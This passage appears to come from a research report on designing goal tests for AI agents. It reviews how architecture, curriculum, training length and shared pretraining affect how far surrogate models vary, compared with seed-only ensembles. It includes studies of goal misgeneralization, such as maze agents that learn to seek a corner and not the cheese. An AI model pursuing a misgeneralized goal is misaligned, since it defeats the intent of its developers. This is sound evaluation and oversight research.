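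The variation between seeds of the same algorithm can differ greatly from one experiment to another. SAD agents scored an average of 4.5 when paired with each other in Lucas and Allen's experiment, but 14.1 in Yu and colleagues'. Adding Other-Play raised the first average to 15.3 and lowered the second to 11.4. The cause is unclear because the two groups used different architectures and training runs. But knowing only that an agent was trained with SAD, a tester could not have predicted how much its seeds would differ.

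## Architecture

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when several fit the training data equally well. *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) gives the example of a function that turns 3 into 6. The same function could turn 4 into 6, 7 or 8, depending on whether it always gives 6, adds 3 or doubles its input.

Part of that bias comes from the architecture. In very wide networks, the architecture helps determine the kernel, and therefore the distribution of functions sampled by training with different seeds. For networks of ordinary size, researchers have to find the bias by experiment. They train networks on data that fit two rules, then test them on inputs where the rules disagree, much as a tester would to distinguish between two candidate goals.

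### Eight architectures and one grammar

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) used the question task that Zhao and colleagues later gave to language models. To turn a test sentence such as "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" into a question, the main-clause rule moves "do" to the front and the first-auxiliary rule moves "don't".

McCoy and colleagues used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. They varied the unit that does the updating, using a simple recurrent network (SRN), a gated recurrent unit (GRU) or long short-term memory (LSTM). They also varied attention, which lets a network draw on earlier words while it produces its output. Location-based attention selects positions without using the words' content, while content-based attention takes that content into account. None of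 these choices has an obvious connection with grammar.

They trained 100 networks for each of the nine combinations. The seed set both the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The table shows how often the median network moved the main clause's auxiliary:

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
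| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs perform about equally well in most applications, and many engineers treat them as interchangeable. But they mostly followed opposite rules when they used location-based attention. This seems to be partly because a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1. When McCoy and colleagues added a similar limit to the LSTM, its figure rose from 5 to 43 per cent, and when they removed the limit from the GRU, its figure fell from 78 to 54 per cent.

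The effect of the attention type also depends on the recurrent unit. Switching from location-based to content-based attention made SRNs follow the main-clause rule more often but made GRUs follow it much less often. A tester who measured this effect in only one kind of network would therefore predict the wrong direction for the other.

Seeds also mattered: among SRNs with content-based attention, the share of main-clause answers ranged from 17 to 90 per cent. This 73-point range is almost as wide as the 77-point gap between the highest and lowest medians in the table. The comparison makes the effect of seeds look larger, because a range over 100 runs includes the most extreme ones and a median doesn't. The seed spread was much smaller in some other architectures. At least half of the LSTMs with content-based attention gave the main-clause answer about 1 per cent of the time or less, so a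 tester using a few of them as surrogates would probably see little sign of the other rule.

An architecture's design does not reliably predict its bias. McCoy and colleagues tested an LSTM variant that other researchers had built to capture the nested structure of sentences, and its median was only 5 per cent. A network that processed each sentence along its correct grammatical tree reached 99 per cent, but the same network fell to 5 per cent when given incorrect trees.

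These biases determine which rule a network learns only when the training data fit both rules. When the training set included examples that distinguished the rules, both the tree-based network and an ordinary GRU learned whichever rule the examples supported, with 100 per cent accuracy on the first word. Both architectures could therefore represent either rule.

In a second task, the networks had to change past-tense verbs to the present, and the training data did not show whether a verb should agree with its subject or with the nearest noun. All the recurrent networks that learned the task and read sentences word by word chose the nearest noun, following the subject rule a median of 0 to 5 per cent of the time. They included the GRU with location-based attention, which had followed the grammatical rule for questions 78 per cent of the time. Only the tree-based network usually chose the subject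 (94 per cent). A set of architectures can therefore look diverse on one test and nearly uniform on another, as the 100 maze agents did when the colour of the line changed.

### How seeds divide within each architecture

Kharitonov and Chaabouni tested four architectures on even smaller training sets: LSTMs with and without attention, a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring inputs through small filters, and a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained each one 100 times with different seeds and counted the runs that followed a rule perfectly on every test input. Three of their tasks work as follows:

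- The network sees four examples like "aaaabaaaa", to which the answer is "b". It can learn to output the middle symbol or the fifth symbol. For "aabaa", the first rule gives "b" and the second gives "a".
- The network sees one example, in which 40 a's become 40 b's. It can learn to count, or always output 40 b's.
- The network sees one example in which a number of a's becomes twice as many b's. If 10 a's become 20 b's, then 12 a's could become 22 (adding 10), 24 (doubling) or 20 (always giving the same answer).

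These counts allow a direct comparison of seeds and architectures. If a share p of an architecture's runs shows a behaviour, the seed variance for that architecture is p(1 − p). The recipe variance is the variance of p across architectures. For the middle-symbol rule, the average seed variance is 0.118 and the recipe variance is 0.075, so architecture accounts for 39 per cent of the total variance.

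| Rule | LSTM | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network | Transformer | Share of variance due to architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output the middle symbol | 5% | 30% | 0% | 69% | 39% |
| Add, after an example with 10 a's | 95% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Double, after an example with 20 a's | 94% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Count, after an example with 40 a's | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 99% |

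In the last row, someone who trained only a seed ensemble of either LSTM would conclude that practically every network learns to count, while someone who trained only transformers would conclude that none does. In the first row, seeds matter more than architecture on average, although all 100 convolutional networks learned the fifth-symbol rule and no other network did. The percentages in the last column give the four architectures equal weight, and a different selection of architectures could change them considerably.

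How much behaviour varied between seeds also depended on the training example. When trained on an example with 10 a's, 40 per cent of the LSTMs with attention learned to add, 28 per cent to double and 18 per cent to repeat the same answer. With 5 a's, 97 per cent repeated the same answer, and with 20, 98 per cent doubled.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni then varied network size and the dropout rate, the share of units that training switches off at random. The favoured rule changed in only 3 of 136 settings, which suggests that hyperparameters matter less than architecture here. Hyperparameters could still change the spread between seeds. For example, all transformers with larger internal word representations learned the middle-symbol rule, compared with 69 per cent of the standard ones.

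Kharitonov and Chaabouni's LSTMs leaned towards the hierarchical rule, whereas McCoy and colleagues' LSTMs followed the linear rule, which is based on word order. Kharitonov and Chaabouni believe dropout explains the conflict, because they found that low dropout pushed networks towards the linear rule, and they had used a rate of 0.5 while McCoy and colleagues had used 0.1. The tasks also differed, so dropout may not be the whole explanation. Still, it would be risky for a tester to assume that LSTMs in general share a bias found in one group's LSTMs.

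### Image classifiers with equal accuracy

Those experiments used small networks and artificial data. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, made a similar comparison with large image classifiers. They compared 82 models with one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the main analysis they kept only models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy, so that differences in behaviour would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

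They measured error inconsistency, the share of images that exactly one of the two models gets wrong:

| Main difference from the ResNet-50 | Models | Error inconsistency | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1 | 0.085 | – |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 0.085 to 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Architecture | 17 | 0.103 to 0.147 | 0.114 |
| Training objective | 2 | 0.125 to 0.128 | – |
| Training data | 4 | 0.125 to 0.230 | – |

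Inconsistency rises from each group to the next, but some steps are better supported than others. The figure for seeds comes from one retrained network. Both models with a different training objective fall within the range for architecture, so they don't show that the objective matters more than architecture. The groups also overlap, because researchers who change the architecture usually adjust the hyperparameters to suit it. Three of the four models in the last row were trained on image-text pairs, which changed the objective as well as the data.

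A little algebra shows how much of this inconsistency a seed ensemble would reveal. Suppose networks from one recipe classify a certain image correctly with probability p, and networks from another recipe with probability q. The probability that exactly one of two such networks is right is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The terms p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) add up to the average inconsistency between two seeds of the same recipe. The term (p − q)² is the inconsistency added by the difference in recipe. If other architectures vary between seeds about as much as the ResNet-50 does, then seeds account for about three-quarters of the median inconsistency for a change of architecture (0.085 of 0.114). For ALIGN, the model at the top of the range for training data, they account for 37 per cent (0.085 of 0.230).

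This result is more favourable to seed ensembles than those from the experiments with ambiguous rules, partly because ImageNet photographs have right answers and all these models had learned to give them on similar images. Matching the models on accuracy also removes some of the recipe variance, because it excludes much worse-performing architectures that a developer might have used.

Even the most different models made many of the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, two models with this accuracy would have an inconsistency of about 0.36. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.76 for the two seeds, 0.68 for a typical change of architecture and 0.37 for ALIGN.

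Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also looked at which images the models disagreed on. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on animals and plants. EfficientNet, which differed from the ResNet-50 mainly in architecture, showed no such pattern. Different training data can therefore shift a model's behaviour in a consistent direction, which is a bigger problem for a tester than scattered disagreements that average out over many test levels.

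### The paths that networks take during training

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, combining several architectures, three optimisers, various hyperparameters and ten seeds. The architectures ranged from simple fully connected networks to ResNets and vision transformers. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models.

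To compare two models, they used the Bhattacharyya distance between their predictions. If p and q are the probabilities that the models give to class c for image n, and there are N images, the distance is

d = −(1/N) Σₙ ln Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

The distance is zero if the predictions are identical. Mao and colleagues calculated it for every pair of models and then drew a map that preserved the distances as well as possible. They used "stress" to measure how well a map preserves the distances. The predictions for all 50,000 training images have 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions captured 76 per cent of the stress and fifty captured 98 per cent.

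Mao and colleagues compared networks that had made equal progress from "ignorance", where a model gives all ten classes equal probability, to the "truth", where it gives the right class a probability of one. Training began near ignorance, and successful runs ended near the truth. Networks with different architectures took distinguishable paths. Within an architecture, networks with different initial weights followed very similar paths, and changing the learning rate, batch size or weight decay made little difference to the path.

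They also trained a statistical model to predict the distance between two paths from the settings that produced them. Architecture was the most important factor, followed by the optimiser and batch size. In convolutional networks, runs with the Adam optimiser resembled each other more than runs with plain gradient descent did.

### Why one map can hold different mistakes

One study found that models trained with different recipes make different errors, and the other found that their predictions change in much the same way during training. These results are compatible because Mao and colleagues' headline figure describes predictions on the training images throughout training. All successful runs start with almost uninformed predictions and finish near the same correct labels. Mao and colleagues suggest that they also learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last. The shared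 map largely reflects this progress.

Differences between finished models are small on that scale. For ten classes, the distance from ignorance to truth is 1.15. Suppose two finished models make identical predictions on 90 per cent of images, and on the rest one gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the other gives the reverse. The distance between them is only 0.05, even though they disagree on a tenth of the images, which is more than two seeds of the ResNet-9 did in Jordan's experiments.

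The models also spread out more on new images. Three dimensions captured 63 per cent of the stress on the test set, compared with 76 per cent on the training set, and the paths of different architectures were easier to tell apart. Among networks that had learned the training images reasonably well, the largest final distance from the truth was 0.02 on training images and 0.58 on test images. The median fully connected network made errors on 1.5 per cent of training images and 39.7 per cent of test images. For the large ResNet, the figures were 0 and 9.6 per cent.

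Mao and colleagues found that networks with the same architecture made similar mistakes on the test set even when their other settings differed. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, was a partial exception, because it produced two distinct paths for fully connected networks and vision transformers. Both studies therefore indicate that architecture matters more than most hyperparameters and that seeds matter least. The results on test images are the relevant ones for surrogates, because a goal test uses unfamiliar levels.

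### Mixing architectures in an ensemble

If architecture adds to the behavioural spread, a tester could train surrogates with several architectures. Zaidi, Zela and colleagues tried this with image classifiers in *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (2020). They first drew five convolutional architectures at random and trained each with 20 seeds on CIFAR-10. When they mapped the test predictions in two dimensions with t-SNE, the 100 networks clustered by architecture. t-SNE keeps similar items together but distorts longer distances, so the map cannot show how far apart the clusters are.

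Zaidi and colleagues developed a search method that trains a pool of networks with different architectures, then selects an ensemble from the pool using a greedy procedure like that of Wenzel and colleagues. In one comparison of 30-member ensembles, disagreement divided by the error rate was 0.946 with mixed architectures and 0.767 with one architecture and different seeds.

The gap was much smaller for some other architectures. The table gives the same measure for ensembles of ten. AmoebaNet and DARTS are architectures that earlier automated searches had produced:

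| Images | Seeds of an architecture from random search | Seeds of AmoebaNet | Seeds of DARTS | Mixed architectures from random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.823 | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.946 | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.742 | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.772 |

On CIFAR-10, AmoebaNet networks trained from different seeds disagreed with each other as much as networks with entirely different architectures did. Seed variance evidently depends on the architecture, so a tester who happens to choose an architecture with high seed variance may get a spread of about the right size. That spread could still be centred on the wrong behaviour, because all the networks share the same architecture, hyperparameters and curriculum.

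Like Wenzel and colleagues' ensembles, the mixed ensembles were selected for accuracy, so they do not represent an unknown developer's choices. The search also covered only convolutional networks, and McCoy and colleagues' results suggest that less similar architectures could differ more in behaviour.

Small changes to an architecture add little variety. Zaidi and colleagues made 20 variants of each of five architectures by changing one randomly chosen detail, such as a single operation. After training, the variants clustered with their parent in both predictions and accuracy. A tester who can train only a few architectures should therefore choose ones that differ substantially.

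### Language models from different developers

Few researchers can afford to pretrain several large language models that differ only in architecture, so most evidence on current systems comes from comparing finished models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better, and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. A correlation of 1 means two judges err on exactly the same cases, so a lower correlation indicates more varied behaviour.

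Two judges based on the same Qwen model, but fine-tuned with different seeds, had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. The average between different models in the same group was 0.24. Changing the model therefore produced more variety than changing the seed. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The main group of ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding the second Qwen seed to its group raised the effective number of independent judges by only 0.11.

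The comparison probably understates how much seeds can change behaviour. Both Qwen judges started from the same pretrained weights, and the seed affected only the fine-tuning, so they probably differed less than models trained separately from the start. The comparison also covers only one pair of seeds, tested with two styles of prompt.

Choosing judges from different model families did not reliably make their errors less correlated. Hossain and colleagues had expected errors to correlate more within a family than between families. The correlation was 0.19 higher within families on the UltraFeedback dataset, but 0.08 lower on RewardBench. In the main group, each family was one model with two different prompts, so these figures partly reflect the effect of the prompts.

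The developer's identity mattered little among the strongest models. Hossain and colleagues compared three Gemini models from Google with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) made a similar comparison of models that judged customer-support conversations against written rules, using Cohen's kappa for the agreement between their verdicts:

| Comparison | Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
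|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Hossain and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | Error correlation | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, rules in Korean | Kappa | 0.697 | 0.687 |
| *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, rules in English | Kappa | 0.745 | 0.745 |

A model's general ability made a larger difference. On RewardBench, the error correlation between a frontier model and a smaller open model was only 0.07. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had likewise found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, so the result isn't just a consequence of better models being right more often.

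*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used the same approach on a small scale. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku chose the same wrong option on 10 (67 per cent) of the 15 questions that both answered incorrectly. Chance would have produced a match on about 31 per cent, given how often each model chose each option.

Two different models can agree with each other nearly as much as two runs of the same model do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found an excess agreement of 0.272 between two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same prompt, 0.203 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and 0.146 between the best-matched pairs of human readers.

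None of these comparisons isolates architecture. Most current language models are transformers trained on overlapping internet text with similar methods. The questions also tend to have right answers or written rules, which many goal tests lack, and this makes capable models more likely to give the same response. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that agents from different developers would behave alike on a goal test.

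Some evidence suggests that models are more alike internally when they share a developer than when they share only an architecture. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compared how 67 models distributed their attention over the words of the same documents. Average agreement was 0.889 between models of different sizes from one family, 0.788 between models with the same architecture from different laboratories, and 0.761 between any two models. The small difference between the last two figures suggests that much of the similarity within a family comes from its shared data and training, although the study measured attention patterns rather than behaviour.

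## Curriculum, training length and shared history

Two developers can use the same architecture and hyperparameters and still give their agents very different training histories. A training history has four parts, which a tester needs to keep separate:

- the situations that the agent met
- the order in which it met them
- the point at which training stopped
- how much of its training run the agent shares with the agents in the comparison

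Members of a seed ensemble normally train for the same length of time on the same kinds of situations, in the same broad order. Each member is usually trained separately from the start, but if a tester builds every surrogate from one pretrained model, the members have most of their training in common.

### Which levels an agent trains on

Agents in CoinRun could learn the wrong goal because the coin always sat at the end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough to prevent this. Other games need more such levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. They varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and tested the agents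 only on such levels.

| Maze | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

These figures are for ordinary training, which draws levels at random. A few separating levels may not be enough, because they have little effect on average reward. Suppose the total reward on a level always lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the goals. An agent that always runs to the corner then falls short of the best possible average reward by at most α. If α = 0.01, training that ends with an average reward 0.01 below the best possible can produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such an agent exists whenever α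 is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training. The proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce it, which depends on the rest of the recipe and on the seed.

They then chose training levels by regret, which is the highest possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent earns. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on exactly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Both methods they tried search for such levels and use them more often. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, stores high-regret levels and trains on them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels to create new ones.

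In the corner maze, with separating levels at 1 per cent, every regret-based method produced agents that went for the cheese, while random selection produced agents that went for the corner. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave ACCEL the exact regret, it worked in all three mazes at every share of separating levels above zero. When it had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's past scores, it did worse than random selection in the keys-and-chests maze. Agents there rarely earned a high reward on the separating levels by chance, so ACCEL underestimated the regret.

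Two developers with the same game, reward and network could therefore end up with agents that pursue different goals because they picked levels by different rules. A seed ensemble trained with only one of the rules would not reveal this.

If a tester trains "cheese" surrogates with the cheese in the corner on 99 per cent of levels, most or all of them may be corner-seekers. The tester should therefore check every surrogate on separating levels before using it. One or two levels may not be enough, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze and found that some agents reached it in some positions but not in others. The range of positions grew with the share of separating levels and with better selection methods.

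### Order in supervised learning

A curriculum can also present the same situations in a different order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020, *When Do Curricula Work?*) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether this helps. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably other networks classified it when they had not trained on it. They then started training on a small part of the data and added the rest on one of 180 schedules, ordering the images from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or at random.

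Many of these schedules beat the average of ordinary training, but with so many attempts some were bound to. For a fair comparison, Wu and colleagues ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No schedule in any order was significantly better than that group. Starting with easy images helped when training was very short (1,760 steps or fewer instead of 17,600) or when many of the labels were wrong.

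This is good evidence that order has little effect on accuracy in standard training, but weaker evidence about behaviour, because equally accurate networks can disagree on many images. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) points out that Wu and colleagues shuffled the images within each stage. It argues that fixed sequences have a stronger effect because shuffling cancels much of the influence that one example has on the next. In its experiments, a structured order removed the long delay some networks have between memorising their training examples and learning the general rule.

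Language models may be more sensitive to order because they usually see each passage only once. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) retrained models on the data from three successful curricula, but in random order. These models did better than ordinarily trained ones but worse than those trained in the curriculum order, so both the choice of data and its order had contributed. With small amounts of data, *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) improved on random order by up to 12.4 percentage points with the RoBERTa architecture and up to 4.6 with Llama.

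Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, looked at which abilities change. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on identical passages in four orders: random, or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by variety of verbs. Most grammar tests showed little difference, but a few showed a lot:

- Sorting by variety of verbs raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 points on average, though the largest of these models did not benefit.
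- Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points on average.
- Sorting by age of learning had no consistent effect.

Average accuracy hardly changes with the order of the training text, but accuracy on one test differs by 14 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Elgaar and Amiri trained models with several seeds only at the two smallest sizes. Sorting also changed when each type of text appeared in training. For example, the frequency order put more computer code near the beginning and more general web pages near the end. The study therefore can't show which feature of the order is responsible for any effect.

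### Order and goals

The most direct evidence on how training order affects goals comes from Brown and Young. They trained 96 of their 108 maze agents in two stages, first to reach one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of them new to it. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often, and was right for 90 per cent of the pairs not used to set the scores.

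Agents continued to value features of their first goal after training on the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model of what training does to an agent's values. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Each stage of training adds to the values of the goal's features until the goal object reaches a target value, then stops. In a simplified version, all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another. If the target is 4, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross is now worth 2, so a second stage with a black cross as the goal has only 2 points left to add, 1 for "black"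 and 1 for "cross". The probability of choosing one object over another is a logistic function of the difference between their values:

| Training history | Red | Black | Cross | Chance of choosing a red diamond over a black diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 73% |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 27% |
| Both goals together | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | 50% |
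| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 12% |

In the first row, the agent prefers red although it trained most recently on black. A tester who knew only about the last stage of training would expect the agent to choose the red diamond 12 per cent of the time, but it does so 73 per cent of the time.

Across all of Brown and Young's agents, however, the order of the training stages explained only a small part of the variation. A version of their model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full model, while a version that used only the last stage did clearly worse. A tester with a limited budget should therefore vary which goals and levels the surrogates are trained on before varying their order, unless the candidate goals share a conspicuous feature.

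When Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. A tester might use such a model to estimate the effect of many possible training histories without training surrogates on all of them. So far the model has worked for one architecture and one algorithm in one type of maze.

### When training stops

A tester may not know how long the agent under test trained. Checkpoints, which are copies of a surrogate saved at different points in its training run, can represent this uncertainty without extra training.

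Researchers have used checkpoints to make partners for cooperative games. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, wanted an agent that could play a cooking game with strangers. They first trained 32 partners, each with copies of itself, and saved every partner at the start of training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end. They then trained a new agent to cooperate with the whole set. To see which kind of variety helped, they compared four sets of partners:

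- Seeds only: 32 finished partners that differ in nothing but the seed.
- Seeds and architectures: 32 finished partners, eight from each of four networks (with or without a memory, and narrow or wide).
- Seeds and checkpoints: 32 partners with one architecture, at three points in training.
- All three: 32 partners with four architectures, at three points in training.

The table shows how many soups the new agent and an unfamiliar partner delivered per game. The human proxy is a network that imitates recordings of human players.

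| Unfamiliar partner | Seeds only | Seeds and architectures | Seeds and checkpoints | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 4.7 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Varied self-play agents | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.2 | 11.1 |
| Untrained agents | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

With the human proxy, adding checkpoints to a seed ensemble more than doubled the score, while adding architectures instead raised it by about half. Adding architectures to a set that already contained checkpoints did not improve the score. The standard deviations for this proxy, over five repetitions, were between 0.4 and 0.8, so the difference between 10.6 and 9.9 could easily be chance.

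The seed ensemble was clearly too narrow for this purpose, but the scores measure how useful each set of partners was for training rather than behavioural spread, much as cross-play scores measure whether conventions match. An untrained partner, for example, is useful because it forces the agent to learn to do all the cooking itself. The sets with checkpoints also contained 96 policies instead of 32, and the four architectures were fairly similar. The experiment therefore does not show that training length adds more spread than architecture.

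A tester also needs to be more selective about checkpoints. An untrained network pursues no goal, so including it among the surrogates for goal A would widen the spread with behaviour that no agent pursuing A would show. A half-trained surrogate is reasonable only if a developer might have stopped training at that point. One simple rule is to keep the checkpoints that are about as competent on ordinary levels as the agent under test.

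Checkpoints from the same run are not independent either. Fort and colleagues found that snapshots of one run differed much less than separate runs did. If the scores of checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three checkpoints from each of 32 runs is as precise as averaging 96 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 48 independent agents.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* that even a set with checkpoints can miss strategies that people use in the same cooking game. They trained a network to summarise a player's recorded game in a short list of numbers and to reproduce the player's moves from that list. They then used new lists to create partners that blended the styles of existing ones. In games with real people, agents trained with these blended partners did better than agents trained with the original sets. Blending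 could also fill gaps between surrogates, but a blend of two agents that pursue goal A might not pursue A, so a tester would have to check this separately.

Longer training does not always change how much results vary between seeds. In small language models trained by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the spread between seeds hardly changed after about 25 bytes of text per parameter. But training length can alter the effect of other training choices, such as the order of examples. When the labels were correct, Wu and colleagues' image classifiers benefited from an easy-first order only if training was short. Elgaar and Amiri's small language models showed the opposite pattern. Their losses were similar under all four orders up to 60 billion tokens, but by 300 billion the models trained in random order had started to get worse. A tester who varies the curriculum at only one training length could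 therefore miss its effect.

### Branching from a partly trained model

Training ten surrogates from scratch takes a lot of compute. A tester could instead train one model part of the way, make ten copies and finish training each one separately. The copies would share their early training, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much this reduces the spread between them.

They used language models with about 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, which trained on 200 bytes of text per parameter. They copied each model after 1, 5, 25 or 125 bytes per parameter. The original then finished its run, and the copy finished on the same remaining text in a different order. For comparison, they trained another model separately from the start, with different initial weights and a different data order. Their measure of spread was the visible part of the error, which is the average divergence of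 the models from their combined prediction. If b is the amount of training before the copy and T is the total, then

share of spread lost = 0.857 × (b / T)^0.445

They fitted this formula to predictions on recent web pages. The last column of the table comes from a different collection of text and covers the five larger of their six model sizes:

| Share of training in common | Spread lost according to the formula | Spread lost in tests on other text |
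|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 50% | 63% | – |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |
| 90% | 82% | – |

The spread falls steeply at first as the shared part of the run gets longer. Sharing an eighth of the run removes about a third of the spread, which fits the earlier finding that networks settle into a basin early in training. For ten surrogates, branching halfway takes as much computing as 5.5 full runs instead of 10, a saving of 45 per cent, but it removes 63 per cent of the spread.

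This measure of spread behaves like a variance when models make similar predictions, so a loss of 63 per cent leaves √0.37, or about 61 per cent, of the standard deviation. In the example of one score with two verdicts, the seed ensembles had a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores of surrogates that branched halfway followed the same rule, their standard deviation would have been about 0.03. The same behaviour would then have raised the odds on goal B from 55 to 1 to roughly 50,000 to 1.

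A tester could try to correct for this by dividing the measured spread by the share that the formula predicts will remain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it, and they warn that it would magnify errors when little spread remains. The formula also fails when two models share the entire run, because they must then be identical, but the formula gives a loss of only 86 per cent of the spread. Each model size had only one original and one separately trained model, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

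### Surrogates from one base model

Most testers who work with large language models cannot pretrain their own. They fine-tune one base model towards each candidate goal, so their surrogates share nearly all of their training.

Many would use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which reduces the cost further. It freezes the base model's weights W and adds a product of two much smaller matrices, so that a layer uses W + BA. Training changes only A and B, called an adapter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on models that had completed 62.5 per cent of their training, and compared them with ordinary copies from the same point:

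| How the pair trained | Share of the separately trained pair's spread |
|---|---|
| Ordinary copies, all weights trainable | 25–38% |
| Adapters only | 9–18% |

Adapters therefore reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Larger adapters did not reliably restore it, and even the largest had less than half the spread of ordinary copies. The adapters also used different optimiser settings, which may explain part of the gap. Mühlematter and colleagues reported in 2026 that adapter ensembles had favourable diversity in classification tasks. However, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the ordinary ensembles in that comparison also started from a shared base model, so they lacked the spread that comes from separate pretraining.

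These experiments measured how small models predict text, while a tester's surrogates acquire their goals during fine-tuning, after the shared part of the run. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found sizeable differences in performance between fine-tuning runs that started from the same model and differed only in the seed, especially on small datasets. The percentages from the branching formula may therefore not apply to a goal test.

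*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) gives more direct evidence that separate pretraining still matters after fine-tuning. The team pretrained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds, fine-tuned the models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how far the answers followed gender stereotypes about occupations. This measure varied by about ±0.11 between pretraining runs but only ±0.05 between fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained model. If these are independent standard deviations, the total is about 0.12, pretraining accounts for 83 per cent of the variance, and someone who fine-tuned a single BERT many times would have found less than half the total standard deviation.

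Surrogates fine-tuned from one base model will therefore tend to understate the spread among agents that had separate pretraining. This narrower spread is appropriate if the developer of the agent under test fine-tuned a known public model. The surrogates should then start from that model, because the agent shares their history and other base models would add irrelevant variation. If the base model is unknown, the surrogates should start from several.

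Testers can rarely afford to pretrain several base models. Each of the 25 BERTs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. But Sellam and colleagues released all 25, and other groups have released sets of Pythia models with different seeds. A tester can therefore fine-tune a few copies of each model instead of many copies of one. The models within each set still share a recipe, so a tester who wants to represent an unknown developer's models also needs base models from other sources.

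## Estimating how much of the spread comes from the recipe

A tester who has surrogates from several recipes, with several seeds of each, can use analysis of variance to estimate recipe variance and seed variance separately. This method compares the differences between groups with the differences within them.

### The nested model

For agents with one candidate goal, the model is

score = goal average + recipe effect + seed effect + evaluation noise

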